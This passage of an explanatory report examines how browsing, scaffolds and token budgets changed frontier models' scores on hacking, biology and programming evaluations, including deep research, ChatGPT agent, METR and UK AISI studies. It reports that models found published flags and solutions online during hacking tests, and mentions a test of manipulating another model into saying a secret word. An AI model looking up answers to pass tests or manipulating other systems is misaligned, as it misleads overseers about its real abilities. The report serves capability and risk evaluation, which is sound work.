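Browsing raised the pass@12 scores, especially on the collegiate challenges, where it added 36 points. These gains may overstate how useful browsing was, because people had published solutions to many of these challenges. OpenAI found many attempts in which the model had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a write-up of the same challenge.

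The last column excludes attempts in which the model found hints or solutions online. The remaining scores were within the margin of error of those without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability, and that contamination explained most of the apparent gain. It used single attempts for this comparison because some challenges no longer had 12 valid attempts.

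The scores also give a rough idea of how common contamination was. Let R be the score on all attempts, F the score after removing contaminated ones, and c the share removed. Since the removed attempts could at most all have succeeded, and assuming that each score is an average over all attempts at that level,

c ≥ (R − F) / (1 − F)

For the collegiate challenges this gives at least 29% of attempts, compared with 14% for the professional challenges and 9% for the high-school ones.

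Pass@12 is especially vulnerable to this problem because finding the answer once is enough. If each attempt has a 29% chance of finding a useful write-up, the chance of finding one in at least one of 12 attempts is 1 − 0.71^12, or about 98%. The real chance varies between challenges, since some have no published solution.

Removing attempts can also bias the score. If the model looks for hints mainly when it is stuck, the filter removes attempts that would otherwise have failed, and the score on the remaining attempts is too high. If the easiest challenges have the most write-ups, the filter removes too many easy successes, and the score is too low. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as when the model finds the challenge's source code or only part of a solution.

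The corrected scores are the better measure of the model's own skill, but they may understate how much browsing helps a real attacker. People also publish working attacks on known flaws in real software, and an agent that finds one can use it against anyone who has not installed the fix.

Contamination did not affect the risk rating. Deep research met OpenAI's medium indicator without browsing, and stayed below the high threshold even when OpenAI counted the contaminated attempts. OpenAI also cautioned that these challenges are much simpler than real attacks, because the solver has one well-defined task, gets a hint, and knows there is a flaw to find.

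### Browsing and biology

OpenAI reported that browsing did help on a virology test, because the model found useful background information. The model could not look up the answers to the test's 350 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which SecureBio had written but not published. The launched version scored 55% with browsing. A research version without the launched model's safety training scored 62%, 21 points more than GPT-4o.

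Another unpublished test covered practical knowledge that people usually get only from experience or from others in the field. OpenAI says browsing added four points to deep research's score, which would mean it scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, but the card lists the two scores in the opposite order. Both scores were above the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%).

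On the other biology tests for which OpenAI gave a figure, browsing added one to three percentage points. The smallest gain was on correcting errors in laboratory procedures, where the launched model scored 27% without browsing and 28% with it. The median expert scored 42%. OpenAI found no benefit from browsing on two programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench (a set of machine-learning competitions).

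These results nearly isolate the effect of web access, since the underlying model was the same. But most of the tests were multiple-choice or short-answer questions, which barely test what an agent can do by combining many sources over half an hour.

OpenAI therefore also asked biosecurity experts from the company Signature Science to explore ideas for new biological threats with the research version. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at connecting knowledge from different sources, but it gave no answers that they judged both novel and technically feasible. Other experts OpenAI consulted thought that deep research would not fully enable an average novice to create a biological threat.

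OpenAI rated the biological and chemical risk medium, as it had for o1. But it warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it expected them to cross that threshold soon. It repeated the "on the cusp" warning when it released o3 in April.

### Whether deep research proved the fear right

The improvement over o1 was large and fast. OpenAI reported that deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate hacking challenges. It scored 30 points higher than o1 on a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff, and 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, where it reached 68%.

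But deep research achieved all these scores without browsing, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the newly trained model. OpenAI (2025) wrote at o3's release that it had increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at inference about tenfold.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam roughly separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. AINews reports that the released o3 scored 20.3% without tools and 24.9% with Python and browsing. o1 scored 9.1%, so the new model added about 11 points and the tools added between 4 and 5 more.

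That split is approximate. The released o3 was not identical to the early version behind deep research, and the exam had shrunk from more than 3,000 questions to 2,500 by its final version. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also pointed out, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the exam's creators had chosen questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This exaggerated later models' advantage over those earlier ones.

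The comparisons with o1 on OpenAI's own tests have similar problems. o1's hacking scores came from a slightly older set of challenges, and OpenAI said the scores might be too low. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had run o1 in a scaffold called Agentless, but it ran deep research in an in-house scaffold built for repeatedly editing and debugging files. Some of the 20-point improvement may therefore come from better software around the model, which was one of people's worries in late 2024. OpenAI did not publish a score for o1 in the newer scaffold.

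The new deep research model did worse than o3-mini on at least one test, a game where one model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. Deep research succeeded 24% of the time and o3-mini 62%.

To check whether the tests in o1's system card missed abilities it already had, someone would have to repeat them with o1 using the same browser and code tools as deep research. Deep research instead shows how quickly OpenAI could replace o1 with something stronger. That makes a system card a less reliable guide to what a company's subscribers can do, but it is not evidence that the o1 tests missed anything.

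Browsing in o3 provides a clearer example of a gap. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported how accurately the model answered factual questions without browsing, although o3 could search the web in ChatGPT from its first day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave results for o3 with browsing and noted that they were better than the earlier ones. With browsing, o3 correctly answered 95.4% of a set of short factual questions and 96.6% of a set about people. The same model therefore did better in use than in its system card. But search tools are designed for looking up facts, so this is little evidence about dangerous abilities.

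The deep research product also changed after its system card was published. From April 2025, OpenAI switched people who had used up their monthly allowance to a lighter version built on o4-mini, which may have performed below the card's scores. In February 2026, it let users connect deep research to outside apps, giving the agent tools that the original tests did not include.

### ChatGPT agent and the high biological rating

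On July 17, 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that could click and type on websites. The new agent also had a command line and could connect to services such as a user's email. This time OpenAI published the system card on launch day.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, 17.4 points more than deep research. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 41.6% with one attempt per question. Running up to eight attempts at once and choosing the answer with the highest self-reported confidence raised this to 44.4%. OpenAI blocked some websites and used a second model to look for attempts that had found a published answer. It counted those attempts as wrong.

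OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as high risk in biology and chemistry, its first model to get that rating, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already close to the high-risk threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

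The agent's results on OpenAI's risk tests were mostly close to o3's. It did no better than earlier models on the 350 virology questions. OpenAI also compared the models without browsing on a new, harder set of hacking challenges and found little difference. Neither model could complete two simulated network attacks unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution code.

On the test of laboratory procedures, the agent scored highest but remained below the median expert. Contamination can affect biology scores too. In April, OpenAI reported that a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals scored 43% on this test, just above the median expert's 42%. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove contamination, and the same version scored below 42%.

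Outside testing gave some evidence that research tools improved performance. Eight people from SecureBio tested a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They found it about as good as o3 on tasks that did not depend on finding and combining sources, but better on those that did. They chose ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, and the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

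That comparison is very small, and it favours the agent because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. On a selection of 25 virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. Both answered the ten easier questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones.

Live products can be hard to test because they can change partway through. This apparently happened when SecureBio tried to run two further biology tests on the agent. The agent began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of searching at length and running code. Its scores fell below o3's, probably more because of this change than because of any lack of ability.

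Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its answers to biology questions roughly as highly as a specialist's, but found it weaker at tasks that required tools, possibly because of technical faults. They thought it could save experienced researchers days of work, but they also found errors that could set back someone with some experience by months. OpenAI's separate trial with novices found no large effect on their answers.

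In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued that the danger might not have been new. He noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 did not provide meaningful help. If he is right, OpenAI changed its rating in July mainly because it had become more cautious. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence.

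ChatGPT agent is closer than deep research to the case people feared, in which new tools push a model past a danger threshold. SecureBio's results suggest that retrieval gave an attacker something useful, and OpenAI's models were already close to the threshold. But OpenAI had again trained a new model, so the improvement over o3 cannot be attributed to tools alone. OpenAI also found the danger before launch, when it tested the agent with its tools, and added safeguards for the higher rating.

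### Other companies' research agents

When OpenAI launched deep research, Google already had a product of the same name. Mowshowitz described Google's version as collecting its sources before writing the report, whereas OpenAI's agent could search again as it went. He considered OpenAI's version generally stronger but slower.

Companies have published much less about the risks of agents than about the risks of the models inside them. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* names them as ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Codex and Claude Code are mainly for programming, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is for operating a computer, so ChatGPT agent is the only one of the four built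 around research.

The AI Agent Index reports on its website that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 agents had no third-party testing. Nine agents had scores on ordinary benchmarks, but often no corresponding safety information.

The index covers agents in general, not just research agents, and includes only those that can change things in their environment. This rule may exclude some products that only read websites and write reports. A developer may also have tested the underlying model with a search tool and reported the result in that model's card.

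Even then, the card may not give a usable baseline for an agent if it covers only the model with its safety measures in place, as Bowen and colleagues found with Google's card for Gemini 1.5.

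## What outside scaffolds added

Chan expected better scaffolds to improve o1 substantially within months. Outside developers usually cannot retrain a company's model, so their results test that late-2024 concern more directly than results from OpenAI's research agents, which ran on newly trained models.

### Outsiders who beat published scores

Chan's example was AIDE, an agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. *AIDE* (2025) describes its method as a search through a growing tree of programs. AIDE starts from a base program and repeats four steps:

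1. The model writes a new version of the base program, guided by a summary of earlier attempts.
2. AIDE runs the new version and measures how well it performs.
3. AIDE adds the program and its score to the tree.
4. A selection rule picks the program to build on next.

After a set number of rounds, AIDE returns the program with the highest score. The model only has to suggest one improvement at a time, and AIDE can go back to an earlier program when a change doesn't help.

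OpenAI's benchmark *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. An agent gets up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with one graphics processor. In AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of the competitions and GPT-4o in 8.7%. GPT-4o earned fewer medals in two general-purpose scaffolds. With six attempts at each competition, GPT-4o in AIDE reached 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview with one.

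These figures show that AIDE was a strong scaffold, but not how much it contributed to o1-preview's 16.9%, because they include no score for that model in a plainer scaffold. OpenAI itself published them in October 2024, two months before it released o1, so by then AIDE was one of the developer's own test setups.

A clearer case came in January 2025, when Weights & Biases, which sells software to AI developers, announced an o1 agent that fixed 64.6% of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. According to VentureBeat, the version of o1 that OpenAI had given developers a month earlier scored 48.9%. The agent therefore fixed nearly 80 more faults, a difference of almost 16 points. Customers could use the version that scored 48.9%, so a mismatch between tested and released checkpoints probably explains little of this difference.

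Shawn Lewis, the company's co-founder, built the agent over about two months. It used o1 at its high reasoning setting to choose actions and edit code, and GPT-4o to summarize earlier steps. The agent tried to fix each bug five separate times, and a final step chose among the results, using o1 to break ties.

Some of the improvements fixed particular weaknesses. Lewis noticed that o1 sometimes lost track of the order of events. It would edit a file, run a test that failed, edit the file again and then report that the test still failed, without rerunning it. He let the agent register commands to run automatically after every edit, so o1 had less to keep track of. METR would probably have called this failure spurious.

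Lewis's earlier posts help separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the repeated runs. A copy of them in SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Shawn Lewis's profile on X / Twitter* gives these figures for a previous version of the agent:

- It fixed 57.4% of the faults with one run each.
- It fixed 67.8% at least once in three runs.
- An average run cost $7.50 and took 13.5 minutes.

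A single run accounted for roughly 8 or 9 points of the improvement over OpenAI's score. The other 7 came from using five runs, the selection step and any later changes to the agent. The 67.8% is far below the 92% that the pass@k formula would give for three runs if all the faults were equally hard. At $7.50 a run, five runs at each of the 500 faults would cost almost $19,000, not counting the cost of choosing among them.

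OpenAI's deep research model scored about 20 points more than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, but it ran in a better scaffold. In Lewis's scaffold, o1 closed more than 8 points of that gap with one attempt per fault. If OpenAI's 68% was also for single attempts, a better scaffold could account for a sizeable part of the new model's apparent advantage.

The largest gain was in mathematics. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes a proof, checks it for errors and revises it. The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. Its accuracy was about 85.7% (36 of 42 marks), compared with published scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% for the three models respectively.

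Even those lower scores came from generating many attempts and selecting among them. Selection fails when every attempt contains a mistake, but a pipeline that finds the mistake can have the model repair it and keep the rest of the proof. The pass@k formula does not apply to such a pipeline, because each revision builds on the one before.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 54 points when a pipeline checked and revised its answers. It finished well ahead of Google's newer Deep Think tier, which had received further training and scored 60.7%, although the pipeline probably used more inference compute than one run of Deep Think.

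Contamination is unlikely to explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, because both came out before the competition. GPT-5 came out afterwards, so its score is weaker evidence. Six problems are also a very small test. In addition, a model can check a proof line by line without doing an experiment.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

If scaffolds can add this much, METR's time horizons might be too low. METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of the two products with its own scaffolds.

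METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Its other scaffold, Triframe, uses multiple copies of the model before every action. One advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start extra agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

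METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To compare the resulting time horizons, it used a bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result depends on chance. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both time horizons. It does this many times and counts how often one scaffold comes out ahead:

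share = (samples in which scaffold A has the longer time horizon) / (all samples)

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's scaffold, was ahead in most samples. Neither difference was statistically significant, which by the usual standard would require one scaffold to win in about 97.5% of the samples.

These percentages measure how often one scaffold beat the other across samples, so the 14.5% is neither the share of tasks Codex completed nor its score as a fraction of Triframe's. They also don't measure the size of the difference. A scaffold that was slightly better on every task could win in nearly every sample, while one that was much better on a few tasks and worse on others might win in only half.

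To make the comparison fair, METR looked for cheating and read the records of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. It rescored answers that had failed only because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, but giving Opus 4.5 four times the token budget barely changed the preliminary result.

Judging by the records, the commercial products may have done no better because METR's tasks had no user to guide the agent. People mostly use these products interactively and can tell the agent to continue or try something else. In METR's tasks, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

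METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could improve both products moderately. It tested Codex with the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might use Codex better, though it doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic advantage than against a moderate one. METR had also tried Claude Code with two earlier Claude models and seen no major improvement.

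METR (2026) found similar evidence when it moved its tests in January 2026 from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, built by the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and GPT-4o's from 9 to 6. Both models scored significantly higher in Vivaria in paired comparisons, which METR took as a sign that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But on the new, larger set of tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

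### A leaderboard where scaffolds mattered more than models

Another 2026 analysis, *Just a Wrapper?* by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, seems to contradict METR. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on benchmarks in programming, science and web use. The data cover 18 models, each typically run in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark.

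A statistical model using only the benchmark and the cost of each run accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding the identity of the AI model instead.

They also found that changing the scaffold could cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 100-fold in the strongest cases. They compared this to two years of progress in models, since the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year.

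However, the effect of a scaffold often depended on the model. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as finding information online and reading files, switching from the general scaffold to a research scaffold helped some models and harmed others. The researchers measured how far the ranking of models changed with a statistic called Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. The share of pairs of models that keep their order is

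(1 + τ) / 2

On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so only about 58% of pairs stayed in the same order. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the order changed much less.

The share of variation that scaffolds explain depends on which scaffolds and models are in the data, so the headline finding does not mean that a better scaffold generally helps more than a better model. Adding a badly broken scaffold would increase that share without making any model more capable. Most of the 18 models came from leading developers, so they may have differed less from each other than a wider selection would.

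Gundlach and colleagues also warned that their results depended on the general scaffold they used for comparison, in which the model takes every action, even searching the web, by writing Python code. They thought the specialist scaffolds might be overfitted, meaning tuned so closely to one benchmark that they would do worse elsewhere. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but that result compared Claude Code with scaffolds other than METR's.

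The researchers recommended that testers who want to know a system's maximum abilities run it in several scaffolds and report the best result. Pre-deployment evaluations are also meant to find a system's maximum abilities, but the UK institute had tried only one agent design in its hacking tests of o1.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The leaderboard's organisers had not designed it to isolate the effect of scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which five models answered the same 139 questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. Starace published his predictions before collecting the data.

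The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts, and a rater reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions.

| Model | All attempts | Without attempts hit by a software fault |
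|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The fault affected the Claude models when they fetched web pages, mostly in the second and third scaffolds. Counting the affected attempts as wrong understates how well these scaffolds did, but leaving them out may overstate it if the questions that required fetching pages were harder. For Opus, the true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

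Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. On the harder questions, the opposite seemed to happen within the Claude family, where the scaffold made the largest difference for Opus once he excluded faulty attempts. GPT-5.5 depended much less on the scaffold, so the effect may depend more on how each company trains its models than on how capable they are.

The 28-point gain is hard to interpret because the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. The ReAct loop gave models a web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds gave them a search tool and a text editor. Starace estimated that these two improved on ReAct by almost the same amount for Opus, 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds of success. The rater therefore seems to have added little for Opus. The search tool, the text editor or the planning that both scaffolds shared may explain most of the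 gain.

More structure can also lower accuracy. On the easier questions, Haiku was right only 22.6% of the time when it had to write a full plan first, 23 percentage points below its best scaffold. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. A reasoning model already plans before it answers, so a planning scaffold might add less in ordinary use.

Comparing the best scaffold with the worst also exaggerates how much users could improve on a developer's test result. If the developer had used the best of the three scaffolds, switching to either of the others would not have raised the score.

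### Why the results disagree

Comparing the baselines makes the results easier to reconcile. Starace cites research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. The lower score came from a deliberately simple setup. When Anthropic described its own tests of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no model had yet passed 50%. If the 62.2% was for the same version, outsiders beat Anthropic's score by at least 12 points, and the rest of the 29-point difference came from using a weak baseline.

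| Model and task | Baseline | Later or alternative setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, software faults | 48.9%, OpenAI's basic scaffold | 57.4%, Lewis's agent, one run | 8.5 points |
| o1, software faults | 48.9%, OpenAI's basic scaffold | 64.6%, Lewis's agent, five runs | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, olympiad | 31.6%, best of many attempts | 85.7%, checking and revision | 54.1 points |
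| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's tasks | ReAct | Claude Code | none detected |
| GPT-5, METR's tasks | Triframe | Codex | none detected |

METR's own scaffolds were already good, and early results suggested that each of the two models did better in the METR scaffold used as its baseline than in the other one. A commercial product therefore had to beat a well-chosen setup. METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 had also found only a small gain over a competent basic scaffold.

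The tasks also differ in how much feedback they give. AIDE can measure how well each program performs, a programming agent can run tests, and a model can look for errors in a proof. Such feedback lets a scaffold discard bad attempts and build on good ones. Kwa and colleagues found that models often could not tell whether their solutions were correct when a task gave them no clear feedback. They scored METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Each additional kind lowered success by about 8 points relative to what task length would predict. A scaffold that mainly reruns and checks work helps less on such tasks.

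Some of the gains also come from inference compute. Lewis's final agent made five runs where OpenAI's baseline presumably made one, and the olympiad pipeline used extra compute to check and revise its answers. METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, so its comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of the software alone. The other results measure what a determined user could achieve by adding both software and compute, which matters more to someone worried about misuse.

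Finally, outside developers can tune a scaffold to a benchmark. The tests that decide whether a fix counts are hidden, but developers still see the score and can keep whatever raises it. Lewis ran 977 evaluations before reaching his final result and studied many of the agent's runs in detail. Some of what he learned, such as rerunning tests after every edit, should help with other software, but other choices may have helped only with these 500 faults.

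A large gain is therefore most likely when the original test used a basic scaffold, the task provides clear feedback and the outsider spends more on each attempt. OpenAI's early programming tests of o1 met the first two conditions. Biology seldom offers such quick feedback.

### The scaffolds nobody reports

Companies have more reason to announce a scaffold that tops a ranking than one that fails. Weights & Biases presented its result partly as proof that its own tools are valuable. If dozens of other teams had tried to improve on OpenAI's o1 score and given up, the published record would look much the same.

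Chance alone can make the best of many scaffolds look like an improvement. Suppose 20 teams build scaffolds that are no better than the original, which solves half of all tasks, and each team tests its own on a different random set of 100 tasks. Their scores will typically vary by about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will appear, on average, about 9 points better than the original. With 500 tasks each, the best team's apparent gain falls to about 4 points. Lewis's gain of nearly 16 points is too large to explain this way, but a gain of 3 or 4 points on a small benchmark could easily be luck.

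Selection makes published results a poor guide to what an average developer gains from building a scaffold. It matters less to a safety tester, who wants to know the best result anyone could get, because other teams' failures do not make a successful scaffold less dangerous. The tester needs to know whether the scaffold still does better on new tasks that were not used to design it.

Studies whose results don't need to earn a place on a ranking can also report failures, which helps correct the record. METR found that two well-known products gave no clear advantage. Starace reported that his planned test of file-reading tasks contradicted his prediction, and that the scaffold with a rater did not clearly help Gemini or GPT-5.5 on the harder questions.

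### How the two forecasts turned out

Chan predicted that scaffolds would improve o1 about as much as they had improved o1-preview, and this was broadly right for programming. Less than two months after OpenAI released o1, Lewis's agent had raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by almost 16 points. Chan gave no figure, so the prediction cannot be checked more precisely, and Lewis's result does not cover o1 pro.

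In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated o1's time horizon with Triframe at about 39 minutes, which does not confirm the four hours or more that Mowshowitz had earlier thought plausible.

METR's original two-hour figure for o1 was not a time horizon, so the drop to 39 minutes does not mean that o1 became worse or that METR had greatly overrated it. Even for people, a time horizon can be much shorter than the time allowed. METR's human testers could spend up to eight hours on a task, but their time horizon was only about an hour and a half. METR thought this figure was artificially low, because its payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up on tasks they might have finished.

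On that scale, o1 performed well below people who had up to eight hours, but the result cannot show whether it matched people who had two or four hours.

For the later measurement, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time improving o1's setup, more than it spent on almost any other model. Kwa and colleagues then examined 32 of o1's failed attempts. In 16, o1 had abandoned the task early, either giving a nonsensical answer or submitting its work without checking it. METR had earlier listed unchecked answers among its examples of spurious failures, and they were still common after weeks of work. This supports Chan's warning that many spurious failures would not be easy to fix.

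## Whether larger token budgets kept raising scores

Lewis's agent and the olympiad pipeline gave models both better software and more inference compute. A user can also keep the same software and raise only the token budget, which takes money but little skill. If scores keep rising as the budget grows, a published score depends partly on the budget the testers chose.

METR found in early 2025 that most models stopped improving well before they reached their token limits. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one of the two government institutes that had tested o1, published a study of the same question, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

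### How UK AISI tested larger budgets

The study covers 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models dating from April 2025 to April 2026. Six of them took part in the main experiment: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. They attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, with 86 jobs to do from a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, from which UK AISI took 100 long software-engineering tasks.
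- FrontierMath, with only 12 problems.
- HealthBench, with 100 hard medical conversations that a grading model scored against doctors' checklists.
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 questions. UK AISI left out the multiple-choice ones so that models could not guess their way to the answer.

UK AISI added earlier results from two of its hacking tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of hacking test OpenAI gave deep research. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that ends with stealing data from a protected database.

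In the main experiment, the models ran in a simple ReAct loop with three additions, including a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The hacking tests had larger budgets of 50 million tokens for each capture-the-flag challenge and 100 million for The Last Ones.

The second addition was summarization. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. UK AISI also let the model submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each answer, the software prompted it to refine its work or try a substantially different approach. A run ended early if a second model judged at least three consecutive answers equivalent.

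Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, the software reported whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, it reported only that it had saved the answer. In all the hacking runs, the software confirmed any success.

UK AISI used these runs to draw a curve for each model showing the share of runs that had produced a right answer within a given number of tokens. A single long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget too. The curve can never fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and later changes it.

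### Gains over typical budgets

UK AISI searched benchmark papers, system cards, company announcements and leaderboards to estimate the token budgets testers normally allow. It found typical budgets of 1 million tokens for FrontierMath, 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam and 16,000 for HealthBench.

Testers using TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit time or turns rather than tokens, so UK AISI checked how many tokens its own runs had used when they reached those limits. The ranges were about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. UK AISI measured gains from the top of each range, so testers who use smaller budgets may miss larger gains than the study reports.

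The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the study's averages:

gain per tenfold increase = gain / log₁₀(largest budget / typical budget)

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
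| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The margins of error on the two largest gains are almost as wide as the gains themselves. On FrontierMath, one problem is worth more than 8 points, so the average gain is between one and two more problems solved. UK AISI used public problems, which some of the newer models may have seen in training.

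Lenient grading does not explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that submits many answers has many chances to get a wrong one accepted, so UK AISI had two stronger models regrade a sample. The original grader had accepted only one of the 2,186 answers that both models judged wrong, and it had rejected 12% of the right answers.

Scores on TerminalBench seem to have risen little, but the token budget rose by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below the figure for FrontierMath. This estimate is very rough because it relies on an estimated starting budget and a small increase. On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the score.

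Submitting several answers helped even where a larger token budget did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of successful runs rose by about 14 percentage points between the first answer and the best one. Nearly all of this improvement came within 16 million tokens, so it does not appear in the table. In the published sources that state how many answers a model could submit, the limit was one. Testers could therefore set a large token budget and still miss much of what a model can do.

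The best way to use the tokens also differed between tasks. UK AISI compared one long run with pass@10 for ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam was 42% with one run and 61% with ten. On FrontierMath, the average was only 3 points higher with ten runs, and three of the newer models did worse, probably because each run was too short. A compute tier that runs attempts in parallel may therefore help little with long problems.

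### Whether scores were still rising at the limit

A gain over a typical budget does not show whether even more tokens would help. For that, UK AISI looked at the last doubling of each budget. If B is the largest budget tested and y(B) is the score at that budget, the growth rate is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million. Dividing the 3-point gain by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) gives a g of about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If that pace continued, the model would score about 53% with 100 million tokens. But g is calculated from only the last doubling, so it cannot establish that the pace will continue.

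UK AISI counted a curve as levelled off if g was below 1 point. By that standard, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag challenges, as were all six at 10 million on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it was not capable enough to get much further. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but seemingly because it had already completed a large share of the steps.

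The standard for "still improving" is low, so the finding that all ten models were still improving does not mean that all ten were improving quickly. Five runs at each of 71 challenges make 355 runs, so one extra success between 25 and 50 million tokens raises the score by 0.28 points. That gives a growth rate of 0.94, just below the cutoff, and two extra successes would exceed the cutoff. However, UK AISI considered these challenges one of the clearest cases in which its largest budget was still too small.

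### Earlier tests that found a plateau

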